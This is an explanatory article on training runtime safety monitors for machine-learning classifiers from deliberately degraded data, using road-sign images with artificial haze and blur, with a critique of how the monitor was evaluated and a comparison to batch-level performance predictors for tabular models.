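# Training safety monitors on deliberately degraded data

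## Why a machine-learning component's failures are hard to see in operation

A safety monitor runs beside a machine-learning model and warns when the model's output may be unsafe to use. One way to build a monitor is to train it on deliberately degraded data. Engineers take examples with known correct answers, add haze, blur or noise, record where the model fails, and train a second model, the monitor, to recognise those conditions. They use this method because nobody checks whether the model's answers are correct once the system is in use.

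A car might have a camera and a road-sign classifier, a model that receives an image of a speed-limit sign and outputs one limit from a fixed list. The classifier is the component, meaning the machine-learning model that the safety monitor watches. Suppose that in fog the classifier outputs 80 for a sign that shows 50. In the laboratory, testers would see this error at once, because somebody has labelled every test image with the limit on the sign. That label is the ground truth, the correct answer used to check a prediction. The moving car has no label, and if some other part of it held the right limit for every sign, the car would hardly need the classifier. The software that sets the speed therefore receives an 80 that looks exactly like all the correct 80s before it.

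A car can sometimes detect a classifier's error by checking the output against other information. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) suggest combining the classifier's output with a GPS position. A vehicle on a UK motorway is unlikely to meet a 30 mph sign, so a reading of 30 there is almost certainly wrong. Similarly, pedestrians do not vanish between one video frame and the next, so if a detection does, something in the sensing has gone wrong. Such checks are useful, but each one catches only outputs that conflict with other information in the car. On a road where 50 and 80 are both plausible limits, they would not catch a 50 sign misread as 80.

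A machine-learning component makes some errors even in good conditions. The sign classifier in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) was right on 98% of clean test images, so it got about one sign in fifty wrong even without fog. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in operation, and it produces no error message. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to three causes. The training data may have gaps, so that a vehicle drives into weather that the data barely covers. The training data may come from a simulator. Or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a medical-imaging model from a university hospital is used at a hospital with very different patients.

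### Why the model's own confidence is a poor alarm

The obvious remedy is to watch how confident the classifier is. Internally, it computes a score for each possible answer, and a final step called softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the number for answer k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The largest of these numbers is the model's confidence. Suppose there are seven possible limits, and the foggy image produces a score of 5 for "80", 1 for "50" and 0 for the other five. The confidence in 80 is then about 95%. The formula uses only the relative sizes of the scores, and takes no account of the true answer or whether the image resembles the training images. A photograph of a grey wall would also produce seven numbers that add up to one, and one of them might well be large.

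Confidence can still be useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example that about 60% of predictions with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct. Developers can adjust a model until this holds on a set of labelled examples, but it may not hold on data that differs from them. According to the National Academies report, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must match what the system will meet after deployment as closely as possible. Developers don't have such data for a shift they didn't expect.

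*Target-Agnostic Calibration* offers one explanation for why the error runs towards overconfidence. Shifts mostly disturb the fine detail in an image, and image models often rely on fine detail as a shortcut to the answer, which makes their predictions overconfident. A training method based on this idea filters out fine detail, and it cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on a medical-image dataset. This result fits the explanation but does not rule out others.

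How bad the problem gets depends on the model and the setting. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, presented the first large benchmark of how uncertainty estimates hold up under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image models go from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift gets worse, while current ones move only slightly in that direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives reason to doubt that better models will eliminate the problem. It tested 16 pretrained models for satellite images, and under the heaviest simulated cloud their mean accuracy fell to 0.15 while they stayed overconfident. A rule to give no answer when confidence is low hardly ever applied, so a system relying on it would have acted on nearly every output, and about 85% of those outputs would have been wrong.

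A classifier's confidence responds to some problems more than others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared the effects of visibly corrupted copies of familiar images with those of images showing unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar class, such as a dog breed missing from the training data. At the same loss of accuracy, corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, while unfamiliar subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Confidence is therefore of some use in detecting fog, but of less use in detecting a new design of sign.

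The separate safety monitor can fail too. Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, has a degradation detection system that is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the software and warn the driver. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation into whether the system does this. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and its file lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and in July 2026 it asked Tesla for more information, including whether drivers get an alert in time to respond. The alleged failure is still under investigation.

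### Three things a monitor can look for

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides runtime monitoring into three kinds, each designed to answer a different question.

A monitor can check whether a system is outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as daylight on a motorway with no fog. This kind of monitor usually applies explicit rules to sensor readings such as position or speed, which makes it comparatively easy to verify and certify. However, as the National Academies report points out, GPS can show whether a car is on a freeway, but checking for fog takes computer vision, which has its own error rate.

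Out-of-distribution monitoring checks whether an input is unlike the training data, because a model tends to do well on inputs similar to those it learned from and badly on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The pictures don't clearly stop resembling the training data at any one step, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and the choice is partly arbitrary.

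*Will this model be wrong here?* Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, and it has an exact definition. Write f(x) for the component's output on an input x, and Ω(x) for the ground truth. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject every other. The set belongs to one particular model. Replace the classifier with another, and the set changes, even if the roads, the weather and the training data stay the same. (The term is not quite settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies "out-of-model-scope" to inputs for which the model's internal representation lacks the features it needs. Here it has Guérin's meaning.)

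It is easy to assume that the three questions amount to the same thing. They do not, and each can get a different answer from the others:

- **Outside the design conditions, but familiar.** When Dario and colleagues checked the training images for a runway detector against the landing conditions they had specified, only 64% fell inside. They removed the rest. Had they trained on the full set, the excluded images would have been out of bounds for the system and yet entirely ordinary for the model.
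- **Unfamiliar, but right.** In the brightness test, the classifier still recognised a cat in a photograph at the strongest setting, where it got most images wrong. A monitor that rejected everything so washed out would have thrown away a correct answer.
- **Familiar, but wrong.** The same classifier misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. No input could be more familiar than that.

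To find out how much the last two mismatches matter, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their record of which test images came from outside the distribution. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects that were not among the classifier's possible answers, so that every output for them was wrong. Even then, it typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker. It also rejected many correct outputs. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs would not fix this, because the simulated detector already identified them perfectly.

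Guérin and colleagues conclude that the goal is to detect the model's errors and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for them. Dario and colleagues, who include some of the same people, treat the three kinds of monitoring as complementary. There is a good argument for keeping the design-domain check in particular. When a car leaves the conditions for which its engineers tested it, nobody has shown that the classifier will keep reading signs correctly, even if it reads the next one correctly.

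### Producing the failures in advance

Whether an output is wrong depends on the ground truth, which is missing on the road. Developers can still build an out-of-model-scope monitor, because before deployment they have labelled data and can use it to produce failures on purpose. They take an image of a sign that they know shows 50, add haze, run the classifier and compare its output with 50. Repeating this over many images and many strengths of haze and blur gives them a record of the conditions under which this particular component goes wrong. A second model can then learn to connect the look of an image with that record, and in the car it needs only the image.

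This differs from most work on monitoring, which, as Guérin and colleagues describe it, assumes that no examples of unsafe inputs are available and learns only what normal data look like. It also does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. The monitor examines only the input, as an out-of-distribution monitor does, but it learns from the component's own record of success and failure. The method depends on the artificial haze being similar enough to real haze.

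Vardal and colleagues, from the universities of York and Oxford, published their version of the method in 2024, building on earlier work at York on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to build one for a machine-learning component in six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage adds part of the argument and its evidence.

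The argument always rests on assumptions about the world, and AMLAS requires developers to keep checking them while the system runs. One of its examples is a pedestrian detector that its developers assume will work only in daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light drops too low.

That works well for daylight, which one sensor can measure. In 2023, Picardi and colleagues addressed the wider problem that a safety case can stop being valid after deployment. The environment may no longer match the developers' assumptions, or the developers may retrain the component on new data, and even a small change in the data can alter a model unpredictably. Under current practice, developers would then have to repeat the whole assurance process. Picardi and colleagues proposed transfer assurance, which would keep the parts of the safety case that still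 hold and redo only the others. The approach is modelled on transfer learning, in which developers retrain some layers of a network and leave the rest fixed.

The process begins with initial development, which produces the component, its safety case and a set of monitors. When a monitor signals a change, or a developer wants to make one, people assess how the change affects the safety case. If necessary, they then retrain the component and update the case and the monitors. The process relies heavily on the monitors to detect changes in the environment, but Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that such monitors are difficult to build because shifts in complex inputs such as images are hard to detect and the ground truth is often unavailable.

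One of their examples is close to the later method. Tests during development could show how a road-sign classifier's accuracy falls as fog thickens, and a simple moisture sensor on the car could then indicate when the fog is too thick for the classifier to work safely. But a moisture sensor measures only one cause, and fog, rain and grease on the lens can all degrade the same image at once. Vardal and colleagues therefore trained their monitor on the images the classifier receives. From each image, the monitor estimates how risky the classifier's output is, whatever mix of causes degraded the view.

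## The method step by step, on road-sign images

Vardal and colleagues work through their seven-step method with a road-sign classifier. Engineers decide what can spoil the component's input and write functions that imitate it (step 1). They apply the functions to labelled data (step 2), measure how well the component performs on each degraded dataset (step 3) and give each dataset a risk level (step 4). Then they assemble the training data (step 5), train the monitor (step 6) and test it (step 7).

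The classifier came from an earlier project, *DeepCert*, in which Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how much haze, blur or change in contrast an image classifier can take before it fails. They trained six neural networks on photographs of speed-limit signs from a public German collection. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of seven limits between 30 and 120 km/h. The two best networks classified 98.8% and 98.4% of the clean test images correctly, and the monitor experiment used the one with 98.4%.

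Scores on clean images were a poor guide to performance in haze. Above a haze severity of about 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network that scored 98.4% on clean images performed better than the one that scored 98.8%. Paterson and colleagues suggested that a car with an extra sensor for haze could switch between classifiers as the haze thickened. Vardal and colleagues' monitor doesn't need the extra sensor because it uses the same images as the classifier.

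### Steps 1 and 2: making the degraded datasets

An influencing factor is anything in the environment or the sensor that can worsen the component's performance. For the sign classifier, Vardal and colleagues start from fog and heavy rain, either of which could make it misread a speed limit and the car drive at the wrong speed. The monitor has to judge only the combined damage to the image, so the experiment uses two effects, haze and blur, instead of imitating each kind of weather separately. The transformation for each effect comes from the 2021 project.

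The haze transformation mixes every pixel with one fixed haze colour:

x′ = (1 − e)x + eC

Here x is the original pixel (three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue), C is the haze colour, x′ is the new pixel and e is the severity. At e = 0 nothing changes. With white haze and e = 0.5, a red pixel on the rim of a sign goes from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.55, 0.55), which is pink. The difference between any two pixels shrinks by the factor 1 − e, so at e = 0.8 a black digit on a white background keeps a fifth of its contrast. The formula treats haze as equally thick everywhere, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs more complex models.

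An image blurs when the optics are out of focus, or when grease or water droplets lie on the lens. To imitate this, the blur transformation replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) · x(i + k, j + l)

The sum runs over a small square of neighbours centred on the pixel at (i, j). The weights α follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, so the pixel itself counts most and its neighbours count less the further away they are. The weights add up to one, which keeps overall brightness unchanged. Severity sets the width of the curve, and a wider curve removes more detail. A 32-pixel image has little detail to lose. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 mainly by two gaps on its left side, perhaps a pixel or two wide, and a modest blur can close them.

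Step 2 needs labelled images like those the system will process in operation. Vardal and colleagues used the classifier's test set of 4,110 images, which it had not trained on. Networks do unusually well on their training images, so a record of the classifier's failures on those would have understated its error rate.

Haze and blur each have five severities (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), and the method pairs every level of haze with every level of blur. The pairing matters because a little haze and a little blur may each be harmless alone but make the classifier fail when combined. This gives 25 datasets, each with a version of all 4,110 images, for a total of 102,750 images. One dataset is the clean original, eight have only haze or only blur, and sixteen have both. In general, n images with f factors at s severities each produce n × s^f images, so adding noise as a third factor, also at five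 severities, would bring the total above half a million.

Vardal and colleagues then checked the images for realism and narrowed the ranges, multiplying every haze severity by 0.8 and every blur severity by 0.6. The original haze range went too far because at e = 1 the original pixel drops out of the formula, and every photograph becomes a solid block of the haze colour. Blurring a solid block changes nothing, so five of the 25 datasets would have consisted of 20,550 copies of the same blank image.

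Paterson and colleagues had already found that the classifier labels this blank picture as a 50 sign. Since 750 of the 4,110 photographs show a 50 sign, the classifier would have scored 18% accuracy on images that contain no sign. Blank pictures are also very easy for a monitor to recognise, so keeping them would have inflated the monitor's test result.

After the change, the haze levels were 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.64 and 0.8, and the blur levels were 0, 0.12, 0.3, 0.48 and 0.6. Vardal and colleagues chose the upper limits by eye, without measuring real fog or lenses. The choice affects every later number, because a wider range would have classed more datasets as dangerous.

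### Steps 3 and 4: finding where the classifier fails

In step 3, Vardal and colleagues run the classifier on all 25 datasets and compare its answers with the known limits. They plot its accuracy for each combination of haze and blur on a five-by-five heat map.

In the 2021 project, Paterson and colleagues searched for each photograph's breaking point, the severity at which the classifier began to fail. They started with a haze of 0.5, raised it if the classifier was right and lowered it if it was wrong, and kept halving the interval until it was narrower than 0.002. This takes about nine tries per photograph. With two effects at once, the breaking point becomes a curve, because a classifier that is right about a sharp photograph at a haze of 0.6 may be wrong about the same photograph at 0.3 when it is blurred. The grid of 25 datasets covers both effects together but lacks this detail about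 single photographs.

Step 4 turns the accuracy figures into risk levels. The thresholds should come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which determines how often the classifier can be wrong before the car becomes dangerous. As an example, Vardal and colleagues suggest "normal operation" for datasets on which the component is more than 90% accurate and "emergency stop" for those below 20%. In the road-sign experiment, they set the thresholds at 70% and 40%.

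| Classifier's accuracy on the dataset | Response of the car | Datasets | Images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal operation | 15 | 61,650 | 60% |
| 40% to 70% | Reduced speed | 7 | 28,770 | 28% |
| Below 40% | Stop | 3 | 12,330 | 12% |

Seventy per cent is a lenient standard for normal operation, since it lets the car carry on as usual while the classifier misreads up to three signs in ten. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that must score at least 0.90, including in rain and fog. That score also counts how precisely the detector locates the sign, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The monitor experiment involved no actual car, and its thresholds are best read as placeholders.

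Every image in a dataset receives that dataset's label, whether or not the classifier read that image correctly. But haze affects some signs more than others. In the 2021 tests, a little haze made this classifier misread some signs showing 70. Haze hardly affected its readings of signs showing 50, because heavy haze pushes its answer towards 50.

The labels are also specific to this classifier. If developers retrain it or replace it with the 98.8% network, the heat map changes and they have to repeat steps 3 to 7. This takes little work by the standards of safety engineering, since the degraded images and their correct answers already exist. Repeating only these steps also suits transfer assurance, the process in which Picardi and colleagues want developers to redo only the parts of a safety case that a change has affected.

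### Steps 5 to 7: training and testing the monitor

In step 5, Vardal and colleagues pooled the images in each band, shuffled each pool, and split it into 80% for training and 20% for testing. This gave them 82,200 training images and 20,550 test images, with the three bands in the same proportions in both sets.

In step 6 they trained a convolutional network, a common type of network for images, to sort the images into the three bands. The network receives only the degraded image, not the limit on the sign, the classifier's answer, or the severities of haze and blur. They did little to tune the network because they wanted only to demonstrate the method.

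They tested the monitor with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five times, each time holding back a different part for testing. This makes the result depend less on any single split. The final monitor put 92% of the test images in the right band.

When the monitor reports high risk, a car could switch to another system or limit what it does, and engineers might have to review the safety case.

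The monitor can only assess images that reach it, however. Each 32-by-32 photograph shows a sign and little else, so other software must first find the sign in the camera's view and crop the picture. Paterson and colleagues describe a two-stage detector of this kind in their 2025 paper, and point out that if the search stage misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. When fog hides a sign from the search stage, neither the classifier nor the monitor receives a picture of it, and the driver gets no warning.

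### How far to trust the 92%

A monitor that always answered "normal operation" would be useless, yet it would be right on 60% of the test images because 15 of the 25 datasets belong in that band. It would make 8,220 mistakes on the 20,550 test images, while the trained monitor makes about 1,640. So a network can estimate from the picture alone how risky the conditions are for the classifier, at least with this haze and this blur.

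Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, though. Only 2,466 of the test images belong in the worst band, so a monitor could class two thirds of them as harmless and still score 92%. Vardal and colleagues also print a confusion matrix, a table that counts the mistakes band by band, which is more useful than the overall figure to anyone who wants to reuse the method. Forty per cent of the test images call for a warning, far more than on most drives, so the 92% doesn't show what share of warnings would be false on a real road.

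A more serious weakness is the split between training and test data. Each of the 4,110 photographs exists in 25 versions, and Vardal and colleagues shuffled the versions before dividing them. Judging from the procedure they describe, nearly every test image almost certainly has a differently degraded copy of itself in the training data. Each of a test image's 24 other versions had an 80% chance of going into training, so the chance that none did is about 0.2^24, which is practically zero. For more than 99% of the test images, at least one version in the training data also has the same label.

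Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage. Here it makes the task easier, although recognising a photograph is not enough to identify the band, because every photograph occurs in all three. A pale image could be a dark photograph under heavy haze or a pale photograph under light haze. A network that has trained on other versions of the same photograph has a way to tell these apart, because it has learned how that photograph looks at nearby severities. On the road, the monitor would not have this advantage with a sign that was absent from its training data.

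Nobody knows how much the leak added to the 92%. It may have added only a little, since artificial haze and blur leave similar traces in any picture. Cross-validation would not remove the leak, because shuffling would also put versions of the same photograph in different folds.

Vardal and colleagues could have avoided this leakage without shrinking the test set by assigning each photograph, with all 25 of its versions, to either training or testing. A fifth of the 4,110 photographs is 822, which in 25 versions gives the same 20,550 test images. The York researchers ask for this kind of separation elsewhere. In 2025 Paterson and colleagues wrote that verification must be independent of development to avoid leakage, and that testers should deliberately look for difficult cases. They had components such as the classifier in mind, but a monitor is also a machine-learning model. Vardal and colleagues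 mention external datasets as one way to carry out step 7.

The test also used exactly the same severities as the training. Both include a haze of 0.4, for example, but not 0.5, so the network could have learned to recognise 25 separate conditions without learning how risk grows between them. The haze formula turns a black pixel into exactly eC, so a monitor could read the severity from the darkest pixel in any image that contains something black. There is no evidence that this monitor relies on that shortcut, but one that did could score well on this test and then do badly in real fog. It would have been useful to compare the network with a simple baseline, such as a few lines of code that measure contrast and sharpness, because a baseline score close to 92% would mean the task was easy.

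The gaps between severities may not matter much for the labels. In 2021, Paterson and colleagues used formal verification to check the two smallest of their six networks on 30 photographs of 70 signs. This mathematical method covers every severity up to a limit, while ordinary tests sample only a few. In all 30 cases it found the same breaking point as the ordinary tests, so those two networks had no hidden failures at lighter haze on these photographs. This gives some support to a coarse grid, although the check covered only haze and left out the larger network that became the component in the monitor experiment. That experiment did not test whether the monitor itself gives the right answer between the grid points.

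The experiment also included no photographs taken in real fog or through a wet lens. The same two formulas produced all the degraded images, for both training and testing. The 92% therefore applies to artificial haze and blur at severities used in training, on photographs that had mostly appeared in training too. Vardal and colleagues call the experiments initial and the results promising, and say the approach still needs validation on more realistic examples.

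### Limits the authors name

Vardal and colleagues mention the uniform transformations as one limit. Their haze and blur affect the whole image evenly, whereas a raindrop on a lens smears one patch and leaves the rest sharp. If that patch covers a digit, the classifier may fail on an image that is mostly clear, and the monitor was not trained on such images. They also accept that realistic applications probably need more factors. Paterson and colleagues (2025) list six for their stop-sign detector (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign), each at three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations.

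The thresholds are another concern. Moving a single dataset from one band to another relabels 4,110 images at once, and two datasets with accuracies of 69% and 71% get different labels although the classifier does about equally well on both. Vardal and colleagues warn that with different thresholds, the monitor might miss more high-risk outputs or give more false warnings. Missed risks seem worse, but false warnings also do harm, because the car slows down for no reason and people start to ignore the monitor or turn it off. Vardal and colleagues left the question of how strongly the labelling affects the monitor's performance to later work.

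The experiment also treats each image separately, whereas a car films a sign repeatedly as it approaches, so a single misreading may do no harm. Vardal and colleagues suggest that the monitor could wait for several high-risk images before it warns. This should reduce false alarms, but successive frames show the same sign in the same weather, so a monitor that is wrong about one frame will probably be wrong about the next. If its mistakes were independent, a monitor that raised a false alarm on 8% of images would raise three in a row only about once in 2,000 times; the real rate is probably higher. Waiting also delays justified warnings.

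### Work since 2024

Vardal and colleagues wanted to try the method next on data other than images, particularly tables of patient data, where they expected step 1 to be one of the main difficulties. It is fairly obvious how a photograph can deteriorate, but a patient's record might have missing values, a mistyped number or results from a laboratory that has changed its equipment. Engineers would have to work out which of these problems matter and how to imitate them.

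The York group does not appear to have published such an experiment, or any other direct follow-up to the monitor, in 2025 or 2026. Some medical work at York has focused on the component itself. In a doctoral thesis from September 2025, Ozturk built a model that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, and used a safety case to guide design choices such as how to handle unbalanced data.

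The 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues, a full account of the AMLAS method for building safety cases, gives monitoring an important role after deployment but lists developing suitable monitors as an open question. It cites the transfer-assurance paper but not the monitor experiment.

In related work, Dario and colleagues tested monitors on aircraft-landing images with different types and severities of corruption. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use field data instead of artificially degraded data. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a component's reliability in each one. A car can collect this data safely by running the component in shadow mode, where its outputs don't affect the driving. The rain in such data is real, but someone still has to determine whether each output was correct, and evidence about rare situations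 builds up slowly.

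## Whether a failure label describes one input, a batch or a condition

In Vardal and colleagues' method, each label describes a condition, such as moderate haze with light blur. When the classifier's accuracy on a dataset of 4,110 images is 69%, just under their threshold for normal operation, every image gets the label "reduced speed". The monitor therefore trains on the same label for the roughly 2,836 images the classifier read correctly and the 1,274 or so it misread.

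At 71% accuracy, all 4,110 would get the label "normal operation", including about 1,192 misread signs. A monitor that reproduced both sets of labels perfectly would flag 2,836 correct readings, miss 1,192 wrong ones and still score 100% on the test. The real monitor's 92% likewise measures how well it judges the severity of the degradation, not how many misread signs it would catch.

The alternative is to label each image by whether the classifier got it right. With f(x) for the component's output and Ω(x) for the ground truth, the label for one input is

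e(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ Ω(x), and 0 otherwise

The images with e(x) = 1 are exactly those outside the model's scope, as Guérin and colleagues define it. A condition label comes from averaging. If T_c is the transformation for condition c, the component's error rate under that condition is

E(c) = [e(T_c(x₁)) + e(T_c(x₂)) + … + e(T_c(x_n))] / n

and the label is the band that contains the accuracy, 1 − E(c). A batch label is also an average of e, but over inputs that arrive together, such as a day's loan applications, whatever mixture of conditions produced them.

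Anyone with the 4,110 input labels can calculate the 69%, but the percentage alone doesn't show how each image was labelled. Vardal and colleagues needed no extra work to get the input labels, because measuring accuracy had already produced them.

Averaging those labels loses useful information only when the image shows, beyond its haze and blur, why the classifier fails on one sign and not another. A network trained on right-or-wrong labels learns how often the component fails on images that look like the current one. If haze and blur were all that mattered, the best possible monitor would output 31% for every image in the 69% dataset, which is the condition's error rate. Road sign images probably do show more than that, since haze causes this classifier more errors on some signs than on others. A monitor trained on input labels could learn to warn about hazy 70 signs but not hazy 50 signs,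 a difference that condition labels would train it to ignore.

### Batches of table rows

Batch labels suit business software, where a model processes many records at once and the people running it often did not build it. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019) proposed an automatic warning for these users. A domain expert lists the kinds of error to expect in the data, and software uses the list to train a performance predictor, a second model that estimates the first model's accuracy on unlabelled data. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2020) extended the idea.

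Imagine a lender with a table of 10,000 past loans, none of which the model trained on. The lender knows which borrowers defaulted. The method then works like this:

1. The software makes a corrupted copy of the table, for example by deleting 30% of the entries in the income column.
2. The model processes the copy and gives each borrower a probability of default.
3. The software compares these answers with what happened. Say the accuracy has dropped from 88% to 81%.
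4. It sorts the 10,000 probabilities and records their percentiles. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, an open-source version of the method from the Spanish bank, uses every fifth percentile from 0 to 100, which makes 21 numbers.
5. The 21 numbers and the 81% form one training example. After many corrupted copies, a regression model learns to estimate the accuracy from the percentiles.

When a new day's applications come in, the lender has the model's probabilities but no outcomes. The performance predictor uses the percentiles of those probabilities to estimate the model's accuracy and raises an alarm if the estimate is below a threshold.

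The whole corrupted table, with its 10,000 known outcomes, supplies a single label. Rukat, Lange, Schelter, Biessmann and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning* that the method therefore cannot identify the records or columns that cause a drop in accuracy. If it estimates 81% for a batch of 1,000 applications, the lender should expect about 190 wrong answers but cannot tell which ones they are.

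The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model that a company rents through a cloud service. It also avoids some false alarms that a monitor of the input data would raise. Rukat and colleagues point out that a model may ignore one of its input columns. A fault in that column would set off a monitor that checks the data, but it would not change the model's outputs or their percentiles.

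However, percentiles don't record which input received which score. Suppose that half of 100 borrowers default, and the model correctly gives the defaulters a probability of 0.9 and everybody else 0.1. If a fault in the data swaps the two groups' scores, every answer becomes wrong, but all 21 percentiles stay the same. The predictor can detect only faults that change the overall distribution of outputs, and it must have learned what those changes mean. BBVA says the method works well when the inputs shift in ways that users know in advance, but warns that it cannot detect every drop in performance.

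Within those limits, the early results were good. On the poster for their 2019 paper, Redyuk and colleagues report testing a logistic regression and a neural network on three datasets with four kinds of shift: missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and adversarial attacks. In most cases the estimated accuracy was off by about one percentage point, and the method could distinguish slight drops in accuracy from catastrophic failures. They left combinations of errors, and kinds of shift that the predictor had not trained on, to later work.

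Schelter and colleagues tested errors that nobody had put on the list. Their predictor still outperformed several baselines, and it was reliable in the majority of cases across their datasets, models and error types. Rukat and colleagues add that a standard list of common errors is often enough, which would spare the domain expert the work. Both findings are encouraging, but reliability in the majority of cases is a modest standard for an alarm.

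Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift*, compared methods of this kind with error predictors, which estimate for each row whether the model gets it wrong. Averaging those estimates gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on the batch. They trained every method on synthetic perturbations of ten tabular datasets and tested it on perturbations left out of training. In the results, published in Dataiku's repository for the paper, one batch-level predictor is labelled "amazon". It is apparently the percentile method, since some of that method's inventors worked at Amazon. Averaged over the ten datasets, its estimates were off by about 7 percentage points and the error predictor's by about 1. The error predictor had the smallest error on all ten datasets. On a dataset of Bach chorales, its estimates were off by 0.2 points, compared with 11.8 for the "amazon"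 method.

So even a company that only wants a figure for the batch may do better to keep the labels for individual inputs and average the predictions. One likely reason is that an error predictor gets more training data. A corrupted table of 10,000 rows gives it 10,000 examples, but gives a percentile method only one. The benchmark used only artificial perturbations, though, and the advantage might be smaller on real faults.

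### Whole sets of images

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) applied the batch idea to images, with an entire test set as the batch. They called the task automatic model evaluation, or AutoEval.

Deng and Zheng trained their first classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of plain handwritten digits. To make a degraded dataset, they took MNIST's 10,000 test images, replaced each digit's background with a patch of a random photograph, and applied three transformations chosen at random from six: contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and horizontal or vertical shifts. They made 3,000 of these datasets, 2,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They made another 1,600 for a second classifier, which sorts photographs into 12 classes such as dog and bus. The strength of each transformation varied from image to image, so each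 dataset mixes severities, whereas each of Vardal and colleagues' 25 datasets has a single combination.

A regression model needs a compact description of each dataset. Deng and Zheng took it from the classifier's internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. They measured how far these had moved from the training data with the Fréchet distance:

FD = ‖μ₀ − μ‖² + Tr(Σ₀ + Σ − 2(Σ₀Σ)^½)

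μ₀ and μ are the average feature vectors of the training set and the new dataset. Σ₀ and Σ are their covariance matrices, which measure how much the features vary and how they vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₀ − μ)² + (σ₀ − σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clean images, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on foggy ones, the distance is 1.5² + 0.6² = 2.61.

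Across the artificial datasets, accuracy was almost always lower when the distance was larger (rank correlation about −0.91). Deng and Zheng therefore fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from the distance alone. They also trained a small neural network that takes the distance, the average features and a summary of the covariances as inputs.

They tested both on real datasets and compared them with a simple rule that counts an answer as correct when the classifier's confidence in it is above 0.7. All figures are percentages.

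| Real test set | True accuracy | Confidence above 0.7 | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 10.1 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits from post) | 64.08 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 64.11 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 93.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The neural network's prediction was within 0.03 points on USPS, but that was partly luck, since it missed by 1.6 to 4 points on the other four sets. Its performance on the digits was still impressive. Without any labels from the new data, it predicted that a classifier trained on tidy handwriting would fail on three out of four house numbers.

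On the photographs, the confidence rule had a root mean squared error of 1.49 points, against 3.04 for the neural network. But without labels, nobody could have known that 0.7 was the right threshold for the rule. A threshold of 0.9 raises its error to 6.96 points on the same photographs, and a threshold of 0.7 gives an error of 18.1 points on the digits.

The straight line underestimated accuracy on Caltech, predicting 79.8% when the true figure was 93.4%. Caltech's photographs show one obvious object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify. But they are very unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data, so the Fréchet distance is large and the predicted accuracy is low. Out-of-distribution detectors make the same mistake when they reject unfamiliar inputs that the component gets right. The neural network did better on Caltech, probably because some of its artificial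 training sets also had simple backgrounds and high accuracy.

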